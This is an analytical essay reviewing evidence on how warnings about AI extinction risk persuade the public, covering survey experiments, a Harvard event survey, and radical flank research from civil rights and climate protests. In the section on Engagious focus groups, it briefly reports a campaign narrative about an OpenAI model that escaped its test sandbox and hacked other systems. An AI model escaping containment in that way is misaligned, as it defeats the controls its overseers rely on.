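If these results carry over to AI, "there is a lot of uncertainty, but AI could be dangerous" is a poor way to warn people, and "I'd say 25%, and I want you to stop it" is much better. They may not fully carry over. Sports fans know that nobody can be sure who will win, so an adviser who claims to be sure looks foolish to them, whereas many people have no idea how predictable superintelligence is. Most of the advice in the 2023 studies came from a statistical model based on many past games, while a campaigner's 25% is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. Van der Bles and colleagues studied facts about the present and past, not forecasts. Still, I expect an audience that understands how little anyone knows about superintelligence to be even more suspicious of certainty about it.

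Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial defence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, but also that advisers seem more expert when their confidence varies between predictions. Soares's confidence does vary. In his chess comparison, he is sure he would lose but not sure how. People who read only the title of his and Yudkowsky's book won't see that uncertainty.

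### How likely extinction has to be

Even a speaker whom everyone believes may state a probability of extinction too low to change what people want from their government. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China. In the first US study, the median participant put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's very highest priority. The Chinese figures were 15% and 40%. The US threshold was lower in two later studies, at 20% and 22% among people who had received no intervention.

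Suppose a listener starts at 5% and moves part of the way towards the speaker's number. If the speaker says 25% and she moves halfway, she ends up at 15%. The table shows how far she has to move before extinction becomes her top priority.

| The speaker says | If her threshold is 20% | If her threshold is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never reaches it | Never reaches it |
| 25% | 75% of the way | Never reaches it |
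| 50% | 33% of the way | 56% of the way |
| Certain | 16% of the way | 26% of the way |

The best argument for certainty I can construct from the survey is that a certain speaker needs less trust. With a threshold of 20%, he needs only about a fifth as much as a speaker who says 25%. He could therefore lose most of his credibility by being certain and still leave the listener more worried.

But the argument has two weaknesses. The book's title is a conditional, so a listener who fully believes it, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, would put the risk of extinction this century at 20%. The threshold is also for making extinction prevention the very highest priority, and governments regulate many things that are nobody's highest priority. Someone who believes a speaker's 10% estimate might still rank healthcare first and support a law on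 AI testing.

People's answers are also unstable. In the study that gave the 30% threshold, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, while 71% gave a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, so at least a third of participants did both. The 5% figure varies too. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, cites its own earlier survey in which the median American put the chance of extinction from AI alone by 2100 at about 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. Extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from all causes, so these numbers depend heavily on how researchers recruit people and word the question.

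Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities and failed. In one experiment, they first asked some participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This made the larger stakes of extinction more obvious and cut the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not significantly change how people ranked extinction against issues such as healthcare and education. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply a disaster's probability by the harm it would do. They gave extinction no higher priority than before, and their median estimate of its likelihood was 5%, compared with 12% among untrained participants.

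The training result supports a warning from Soares's comment thread. People often hear that they should worry about something very unlikely because it would be so terrible, and they learn to ignore such arguments. Soares agrees that such arguments do a lot of damage, and he thinks people who believe the danger is substantial should say so. Neither experiment tested his alternative, because nobody tried to persuade participants that extinction was likely, so we don't know whether coming to believe in a 50% risk would change someone's priorities.

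### What someone at 25% can honestly say

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly believe the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments fail to act, and people routinely say "you'll die" about things that kill nine people in ten. The title is shorthand, because it leaves out the book's proviso about current techniques. I don't think that makes it an exaggeration coming from them, but a reader who takes it literally will think they have no doubt.

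Someone who puts the risk at 25% would be lying if they said the same sentence. Repeating it out of solidarity would also be risky, because a journalist who discovered their private estimate could reasonably ask what else they had exaggerated. But moderates can also mislead people by understating the risk. One of Soares's examples of cowardice is a speaker who thinks the danger is substantial but talks about "unlikely but extreme cases". A politician who hears this will think the speaker means a risk well below 25%.

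Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 25% can honestly say most of what Soares recommends. He suggests calling the race to superintelligence "ridiculously risky", and few people would board a plane with a one in four chance of crashing. He also suggests telling listeners that AI is their most likely cause of death. At 25%, this would be true for a young American. Heart disease, the leading cause of death in the United States, accounts for about a fifth of deaths, and a 25% chance of dying from AI would lower her chance of dying from heart disease to about 15%. A speaker could tell her with complete confidence that AI is her most likely cause of death and also give the 25% estimate, which is roughly the combination that did well in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments.

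### Who checks the speaker

A sincere speaker can still be wrong, and Shlegeris thinks radicals get less help than moderates in noticing their mistakes. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he defines moderates as people who seek fairly cheap safety measures, usually by persuading AI companies to adopt them. As a moderate himself, he spends his time arguing with company staff who know a lot about AI and will judge him harshly if he bluffs. He expects to learn from them, and he can add caveats without worrying about being less persuasive. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less about AI and whose attention they have to grab. Shlegeris thinks this rewards confidence and slogans over accuracy and has made many radicals sloppy.

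A listener who accepts this has reason to discount a speaker's certainty, because she can't tell how much of it comes from the argument and how much from the speaker's job. But she should discount the moderates' caution too. Shlegeris concedes that people who work with AI companies can become too friendly to them, and he doesn't claim his point shows that moderates are right overall. One commenter compared his argument to telling people to look for their keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there. Moderates may get better feedback partly because they have chosen easier questions.

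Yudkowsky replied more angrily, arguing that moderates select beliefs for sounding reasonable. He pointed to two reports associated with the funder Open Philanthropy that he thinks badly underestimated AI. He also criticized extremism for its own sake, mocking the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for claiming to be 99.9999% sure of doom. Other commenters pointed out that Yudkowsky had got the date of one report wrong and misdescribed the other, and he accepted the corrections. The exchange slightly supports Shlegeris's complaint about sloppiness, but it also suggests that radicals, too, get their mistakes corrected if they keep arguing with well-informed people.

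## What tests of AI extinction messages have found

Studies of smokers, climate campaigns and sports forecasts offer only indirect evidence of how people respond to warnings about AI. Since 2024, a few researchers have tested messages about AI directly. Extinction did badly when they compared it with other harms from AI, and critics of absolutist messaging often cite only that result. A larger set of experiments, which compared extinction warnings with no warning at all, had more favorable results. The two findings are compatible because a message can persuade people and still come last in a comparison.

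### Extinction against other harms

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which of 18 short messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

The survey used a best-worst method, also called maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions, so each message appeared about 3,540 times, or a little over three times per person. If nobody had any preferences, each message would have been picked about 886 times as most compelling and as many times as least compelling.

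The simplest score for a message is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of times it appeared. A message with 1,200 wins and 500 losses in 3,540 appearances would score about 0.2. Messages about jobs had the highest average score and those about existential risk the lowest. Existential risk came last or second-last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

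Forcing people to choose has a real advantage, because respondents who rate messages one at a time tend to say that everything is important. The cost is that one message can win only if another loses. The scores always add up to zero, whether people love all 18 messages or hate them all. Suppose that researchers could measure how much each theme changes support for AI regulation, in percentage points. Here are two invented sets of results:

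| Theme | If the messages mostly work | If they mostly fail |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +12 | +3 |
| Children | +10 | +1 |
| Existential risk | +5 | −4 |

The themes are in the same order in both columns, with the same gaps between them, so a best-worst survey could produce identical scores in the two cases. In the first case, a campaigner who talks about extinction is doing some good but could do more by talking about jobs, while in the second she is driving supporters away and should stop.

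Polls that ask about extinction on its own suggest that the theme does not repel most people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. However, agreeing with a statement in a poll is not the same as being persuaded by a message.

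Wording also matters a lot when each theme has only three messages. People so disliked one mental health message, about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore", that it lowered the average for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that they could test only a few of the many possible messages. Better-written messages might have improved the result for existential risk too.

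Respondents were also predicting what would move them, which people aren't very good at. In the Extinction Rebellion trial, focus groups mostly preferred polite advertisements, but Facebook users clicked more on the urgent ones. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar problem with jobs, their own winning theme. People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the issue as a reason for political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

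Some results fit poorly with the researchers' theory that people reject extinction messages because they can't bear reminders of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, even though these weapons can kill enormous numbers of people. Messages about children also did very well, and focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. These results better fit the researchers' other explanation, that AI takeover is too abstract for people to relate to.

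### The British trial

A 2026 trial by the think tank Social Change Lab came closer to measuring action. The trial was randomised, and the lab published its plan before collecting data. It had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a tech founder new to AI safety, describes the results.

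On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. Job losses did much worse here than in the American survey. The studies differ in country and method, so the difference may have several causes, but it is what one would expect if people find job losses alarming and still regard them as their own problem.

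Social Change Lab's post doesn't explain how it built the index, so the meaning of extinction's score of 14 is unclear. If the researchers set the most effective harm to 100 and measured the rest against it, reading about extinction had 14% of the effect of reading about environmental harm. For example, if environmental harm had raised willingness to act by 10 points, extinction would have raised it by 1.4, a small gain. If the index instead combines several rankings, extinction could have had no effect or a negative one. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who opposes much AI regulation, wrote in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that a British study had found that the extinction message "largely failed", but a relative score can't establish that.

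The researchers also gave people a real petition calling for AI regulation, which is potentially a more useful test. More than a quarter of the sample, or over 860 people, signed it, a high rate for something that commits a person to a position. But that figure covers the whole sample. To judge the extinction message, one would need to compare the signing rate among people who read about extinction with the rate among people who read nothing about AI.

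Even then, small differences would be hard to interpret. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab planned to divide its participants into eight groups. If the final trial kept eight groups, each had about 430 people. Two groups of that size that were equally likely to sign would still differ by 5 percentage points or more about one time in eleven, by chance. The trial could detect a large drop in signing caused by the extinction message, but it might miss a small decrease or increase.

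According to the forum post, events outside the laboratory confirm the result. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew around 300 people to its biggest protest so far, in London in February 2026. In the same period, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small town in Pennsylvania collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

This comparison is a bit unfair, because signing a petition is much easier than travelling to a march. The people in Pennsylvania also had a good chance of overturning a specific local decision. In Witte's model of fear appeals, they had far more response efficacy than someone marching for a treaty between the United States and China. So the difference may come as much from what campaigners asked people to do as from what they warned them about.

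The post also mentions that the advocacy group ControlAI, with a team of three, used extinction messaging to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Neither the American survey nor the British trial was aimed at politicians, and a message that doesn't persuade the average adult could still persuade someone who has an hour to hear the argument and the power to act on it.

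### Making extinction less abstract

If abstractness is the main problem with extinction messages, campaigners could try making them more concrete. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which people read stories about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about identifiable individual victims raised it significantly more than those about statistics. Participants found the individual stories more vivid, which explained the difference. Messages about the death of everyone don't single out a victim. Describing one family's last week might work better, but it would mean describing something that hasn't happened, and sceptics would call it science fiction.

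Campaigners could also lead up to extinction instead of starting with it. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened to messages about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one narrative in support of safety guardrails worked with all four groups. The narrative begins with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then describes an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", a closed test environment, and hacked others. It mentions catastrophe only at the end.

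That order makes sense, because the middle step lets people relate the final step to a real event. But focus groups are small, and the success of the whole narrative doesn't show that the ending helped. The part about their children may have persuaded listeners, who merely put up with the rest. The narrative is also a case for guardrails, a much smaller request than a halt.

### What people believe after a warning

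To learn whether an extinction warning changes anyone's mind, researchers need a group that hears no warning. Comparisons between harms can't show this. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three preregistered experiments that included such a group. They ran them between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States.

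One study mainly tested the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Some critics add that this distraction suits technology companies. Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's were about immediate harms, and the third's were about benefits. A control group saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the New York Times.

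The existential headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the effect was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. An effect of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point while the rest stay where they were, which is fairly large for a few headlines. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the effect was 0.31 points, but it was no longer clearly different from zero after the researchers corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing.

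The distraction theory did less well:

| Rating of immediate harms | Change after existential headlines |
|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | Up 0.18 on a five-point scale in the first experiment; no clear effect in the third |
| Likelihood | Up 0.36 on a ten-point scale in the second experiment, but not clearly different from zero; no effect in the third |
| Impact if they happened | Down 0.42 on a ten-point scale in the second experiment, just short of significance after correction; no effect in the third |

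The fall in perceived impact is the only hint that extinction messages distract from immediate harms, and it didn't reappear in the third and largest experiment. Participants in every group remained more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. These results are reassuring for campaigners who want to mention extinction without undermining colleagues who work on bias or fraud.

Online experiments that show people headlines don't completely settle whether extinction messages distract from other AI harms, because they test only individuals. Newspapers have limited front-page space and committees have limited hearing time, so extinction could crowd out other harms there even if individuals can worry about both.

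The experiments are also less informative about extinction than their size suggests. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and later worried that this question combined different judgements. Someone could agree that AI is capable of wiping out humanity and still think it won't. They also asked some participants to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, and others about policies for governing AI. Those answers would be the most relevant to regulation, but the main article discusses only beliefs about AI's capabilities, likely effects and impact.

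Oddly, the study's participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they came about, as roughly equal to the impact of immediate harms. Taken literally, this means they thought human extinction would be about as bad as harms like biased algorithms. They may have used the ten-point scale loosely, or a few headlines may not have led them to imagine extinction at all. Either way, the result fits the finding by Coleman and colleagues that drawing attention to the stakes of extinction doesn't automatically change people's priorities.

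### An hour with the book's argument

People at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 heard a much fuller version of the case. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

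Attendees filled in the same anonymous survey before and after the event. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees. The median estimate in this group rose from 50% to 70%.

The rise in the median from 50% to 70% overstates how much the evening persuaded people. They chose from seven ranges, and the medians are the midpoints of two of them, 40–60% and 60–80%. A median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle cross a boundary. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down.

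Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates, none lowered them, and the average rise was 12 points. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Two people changing their minds is very thin evidence that the argument works only on people who don't know the replies to it.

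The survey offers a rough measure of how much an audience trusts an absolutist speaker. The question assumed that companies would be unimpeded, which is close to the condition in the book's title, so someone who fully accepted the title would have chosen "above 95%". The average attendee moved about 13% of the way from her starting point to complete certainty, and the average newcomer moved roughly 24%. A member of the public who started at 5% and moved by the same proportions would end up at about 17% or 28%. The typical American in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues had to put the risk at 20% to 30% before making extinction society's highest priority, so an hour with Soares might bring that member of the public close to that point or just past it.

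The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk with an alarming title, so they were not typical Americans. Before it began, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96% did, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed when asked the same question in 2024. People who think the idea is silly might have been persuaded less, or might have left early.

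The survey also had no control group, such as people who attended a talk on something else and answered the survey twice. Some attendees may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares, even anonymously. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if unconvinced people were more likely to skip the second, the remaining answers would exaggerate the effect. Soares also co-wrote the paper, although he and Kestin discuss most of these problems in it. The survey is best read as showing that most of a sympathetic audience can hear the full argument, with objections, without recoiling from it.

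Attendees weren't asked whether they wanted a halt or planned to do anything. An experiment on jobs suggests that this omission could matter. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a nearer date made workers slightly more worried but didn't significantly change their views about government safety nets. Presumably, extinction messages can also make people more anxious without changing their policy views.

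### Whether public concern has fallen

Two accounts of polling by the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, disagree about how public concern has changed since 2023, when warnings from prominent scientists began to fill the news. Neither reports the increase one might expect if extinction messaging worked. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that Seismic found concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2023 British government survey and Seismic's 2025 polling as evidence that concern has held steady at around 60%.

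The figure showing steady concern is more believable. Trippenbach and Scala work for Seismic, so they should know what its polling found. They also had good reason to report any fall, because their paper argues that extinction messaging has failed, and a collapse in concern during three years of warnings would have been their best statistic.

The survey they describe also took place in a single month, June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of five countries, so it can't measure a two-year decline. The 67% must come from an earlier poll, which may have asked a different question or covered different countries. For instance, a question about being "concerned" will get a much higher figure than one about being "very concerned", so comparing the two would show a fall even if opinion hadn't changed. This is only a guess about what went wrong, and the two accounts still conflict, but nobody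 should use the drop from 67% to 36% as evidence against extinction messaging without finding out where both numbers came from.

Differences of that size between polls are common. Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites one survey in which 22% of people thought extinction from AI was moderately likely within 50 years, and a YouGov poll in which 44% thought AI was very or somewhat likely to lead to extinction. The gap does not show that public fear doubled between the two polls.

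Steady concern isn't much of a success for the warnings either. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that Google searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly around the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023 and otherwise stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they climbed along with news coverage of a teenager's suicide. The data end in September 2025, before the book by Yudkowsky and Soares reached the best-seller list. Search traffic also measures curiosity more than political support, but if the 2023 warnings had created a large public demand for regulation, it should have left some trace in the search data.

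### Which parts of the message the tests varied

None of these studies changed a warning's severity, certainty or demand while leaving the other two alone.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Severity, certainty or demand |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Theme and persuasive tactic | Severity, mixed up with topic |
| Social Change Lab | The harm people read about | Severity, mixed up with topic |
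| Hoes and Gilardi | Existential, immediate or positive headlines, or none | Severity, mixed up with topic |
| Kestin and Soares | Nothing, since everyone attended the same event | None |
| Menon and Zhang | The date of a forecast about AI | None |

Extinction is worse than job losses, but it is also less familiar, further from daily life and harder to picture, so the effect of severity is unclear. None of the researchers compared "AI will kill everyone" with "there is a 25% chance that AI will kill everyone", so the effect of certainty is unknown.

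Moderates should therefore be careful about using the rankings against MIRI. If the public finds extinction too remote to care about, everyone who mentions it has a problem, including the Center for AI Safety with its hedged sentence about "the risk of extinction". The rankings support talking about jobs, children or data centres, but they don't support the idea that a campaigner who does talk about extinction should add a probability.

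The tests also predate a warning by Jacob Coxon that went viral in September 2026. Engagious ran the last of them on 20 August. Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed the warning and put the odds of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. People who have heard this from someone inside an AI company may respond differently when a campaigner repeats it.

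A direct test of certainty would not be difficult. Researchers could write four versions of a short article about superintelligence. Each would say either that superintelligence will kill everyone or that there is a 25% chance it will, and would call for either a halt or mandatory safety testing. The researchers could then offer every reader the same petition for AI regulation. If about a quarter of readers signed, as in the British trial, roughly 2,500 people would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point effect of certainty, and the same readers could be used to test the effect of the demand. Another 1,250 could read an unrelated article, to show whether any of the four versions was better than no message. The experiment would need only slightly more people than Social Change Lab recruited. Researchers could also ask readers what they now think of campaigners who want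 only safety testing, since an absolutist message could change how reasonable those campaigners seem even if it won no support for a halt.

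## Whether radical campaigners help or hurt moderate ones

When a movement's radicals change how much support its moderates get, sociologists call this a radical flank effect. The effect is positive if support rises and negative if it falls. For example, a voter who has heard MIRI demand a worldwide ban on superintelligence might find a moderate's call for mandatory safety testing sensible by comparison, or she might decide that everyone who worries about AI is unreasonable.

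If radical campaigners help moderate ones on AI, a campaigner who says that everyone will die could help to pass a law on safety testing even if hardly anyone believes her. If they hurt moderate ones, she could cause that law to fail even if she persuades a lot of people to want a halt.

Radical campaigners could help moderate ones through contrast, because people judge a proposal partly by comparing it with whatever else they have seen, and a small request looks smaller beside a huge one. Radicals could also hurt moderates by association, since people who dislike the radicals extend that dislike to anyone who seems to be on the same side. Both effects can occur in the same person, and a study of public support measures only the net result.

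### Money for the civil rights movement

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in the 1980s while studying the American civil rights movement. Many people believed that militant black activists had damaged the movement by provoking a white backlash. Haines tested this by collecting figures for the outside income of seven organisations between 1952 and 1970, ranging from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee.

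Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, reports that moderate civil rights groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, while the two most radical groups lost income after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money. He also argued that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act, which met long-standing moderate demands, because more and more black Americans seemed to be giving up on gradual methods.

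Morgan recommends Haines's book but points out that 46% of the income figures were estimates or missing. Haines also had no income figures for the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, although he thought their growing appeal had made moderates more acceptable.

Even perfect records would leave the cause unclear. Donors may have given more to moderates because the radicals frightened them, or because segregation was on the news every night. The cause could also run the other way, since radicals sometimes turn to drastic methods because moderates are getting all the attention. To separate these explanations, researchers need to control who hears about the radicals.

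### Radical methods and radical demands

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, used two online experiments with 2,772 participants to test how radical groups affect support for moderate ones. They also separated a group's methods from its demands, which usually go together.

In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. The researchers varied the first group's agenda and tactics. The group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

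The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate groups. The radical agenda was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the moderate one was to phase them out of cars and heating over 15 years. Groups with radical tactics damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the second. Both effects are about 0.14 standard deviations, half the average effect of a fear appeal. Participants also saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more. In the second experiment, they were more willing to attend its events or sign its petitions. The effect didn't depend on which political party people supported, and Simpson and colleagues found no damage to support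 for the wider cause.

A radical agenda had no clear effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. In the first, it made people identify with the moderate group a little more, and in the second, it changed nothing. The researchers suspect that the public takes actions more seriously than mission statements, which any group can write to suit itself.

The animal rights experiment suggests that MIRI may not be helping moderate campaigners. MIRI publishes books and talks to policymakers, but its prediction and its demand for a halt are radical. In the experiment, a radical agenda didn't help the moderates, and it cut support for the radical group itself by 1.9 points out of seven, about twice as much as radical tactics did.

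The averages for each combination leave MIRI's supporters a little more room than the headline result does:

| The other group's tactics and agenda | Support for moderates, animal rights (7-point scale) | Support for moderates, climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate agenda | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate tactics, radical agenda | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, moderate agenda | 5.32 | 73.5 |
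| Radical tactics, radical agenda | 5.17 | 72.8 |

MIRI belongs in the second row. In both experiments, the moderates did slightly better there than in the first row, by 0.22 and 1.8 points. Either difference could easily be due to chance, but both are in the direction MIRI's supporters would hope for.

The radical agenda was also less shocking than the radical tactics. In the climate experiment, participants rated the radical tactics 46 points more radical than the moderate ones, but the radical agenda only 26 points more radical than the moderate one. If moderates gain in proportion to how radical the other group looks, the radical agenda should have raised their support by about 2 points, and an experiment of this size would miss an effect that small more than half the time. The result therefore shows that radical demands help moderates less than throwing stones does, but not that they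 have no effect, let alone that they do harm.

Speech can also count as a tactic. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. A calm statement that superintelligence would kill everyone is probably not inflammatory in this sense, but Soares's musing in October 2026 about air strikes on Canadian data centres might be. If so, moderates could gain more from the contrast, but the same paper reports three experiments in which extreme tactics reduced support for the cause itself.

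### Experiments with less encouraging results

Simpson and colleagues admit that their method encouraged participants to contrast the two groups. Participants read about both within minutes, which made the difference hard to miss. Someone who hears about the moderates months after the radicals may remember only that animal rights activists throw entrails.

Other researchers have had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) gave people a fake newspaper article about a protest movement with two groups. Depending on the version, both groups were peaceful, both were violent, or a peaceful main group appeared beside a smaller violent one. In Britain, 485 people read about a dispute over sustainable food at a university, in which the violent protesters harassed people who disagreed with them. In the United States, 455 people read about opposition to fracking.

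The British moderates gained support when the other group was violent, as Simpson and colleagues would predict. In the American experiment, the contrast mainly hurt the radicals, who lost support when they appeared beside a peaceful group. People who already sympathised with the American movement reacted most strongly. Dasch and colleagues also defined radicals by their methods, so neither experiment provides much evidence about a peaceful group with an extreme demand.

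The largest test found no benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, nearly three times as many people as Simpson and colleagues recruited. The protests ranged from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. Extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger losses for more extreme protests. There was no detectable increase in support for a more moderate climate group.

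Two of the researchers who found the positive effect had earlier found similar damage. In all six experiments in *Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), people supported a movement less when its protests were extreme, and in five they also supported its central aim less. The causes included animal rights and opposition to abortion. The 2022 experiments found no such damage, perhaps because everyone in them also read about a peaceful group, which may have reminded them that people can object to factory farming without advocating violence.

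According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), experiments with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults found that disruptive protests could turn people against the activists but produced no evidence of harm to the wider climate movement. On the whole, experiments show that radicals make themselves unpopular, but results differ on how they affect the rest of their movement.

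### What happened around real protests

Researchers studied a real radical flank, the British group Just Stop Oil, which wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. During the week of 7 November 2022, its supporters climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped the traffic. Social Change Lab commissioned a YouGov survey just before the protests and contacted the same people again afterwards. 1,415 people answered both times.

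People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate environmental group (p = 0.004), and to support it more (p = 0.007). Links at least this strong would each appear less than 1% of the time if no real link existed. Over the same period, the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

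Even if the link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth is entirely causal, the protests explain only about a third of the rise in support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point went with 0.09 points more support. Multiplying the two gives a rise of about 0.02 points, whereas support actually rose by 0.06.

The link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth may not be entirely causal, either. The COP27 climate summit took place during the same fortnight, and someone who started reading more climate news would have come across both the summit and the protesters. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with support for climate policies, which a general interest in the summit should also have raised. This is a fair point, but the result is awkward for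 campaigners, who presumably want the policies. The estimated link with policy support was slightly negative, though not clearly different from zero, and seemed to come from people who were already unenthusiastic about Friends of the Earth.

German news coverage shows a similar split. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments by their attitude to Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorised marches. They checked whether that attitude changed when newspapers wrote more about Last Generation, which blocked roads. To allow for other trends, they compared any change with the change when newspapers wrote more about Fridays for Future itself.

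Over a 30-day window, coverage of the road blockers was associated with more favourable articles about the marchers and more favourable comments from readers of left-leaning outlets, but more hostile comments in right-leaning outlets. Over longer periods the benefits disappeared, and the only remaining effect was less favourable comments about the marchers from left-leaning readers. If AI campaigning follows the same pattern, one best-selling book would help moderates for about a month. The hostility in right-leaning outlets may be less relevant to AI, because attitudes to AI do not yet follow party lines as closely as attitudes to climate change do.

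### Who the AI radicals are

Just Stop Oil combined drastic methods with what its members considered a modest demand. Supporters who spoke to a researcher for Waging Nonviolence (2023) said that this moderate demand balanced the tactics. The AI movement, by contrast, mostly makes an enormous demand using very orderly methods.

About 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on 28 February 2026, in a protest that PauseAI helped to organise. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes the march briefly holding up traffic near King's Cross while a cyclist at the back played Daft Punk. Afterwards the marchers discussed their fears about AI in small groups, and the organisers welcomed respectful disagreement. Pull the Plug, a new group that co-organised the event, counted 500 people over the whole day. PauseAI's protest the previous summer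 had drawn only a few dozen.

The message was less absolute than MIRI's, too. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) quoted Stuart Russell as saying that most experts put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50 percent if companies succeed in building a superintelligence. The marchers asked the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. The group also lobbies conventionally. PauseAI UK reports that volunteers who attended a conference with members of the European Parliament later met their own representatives.

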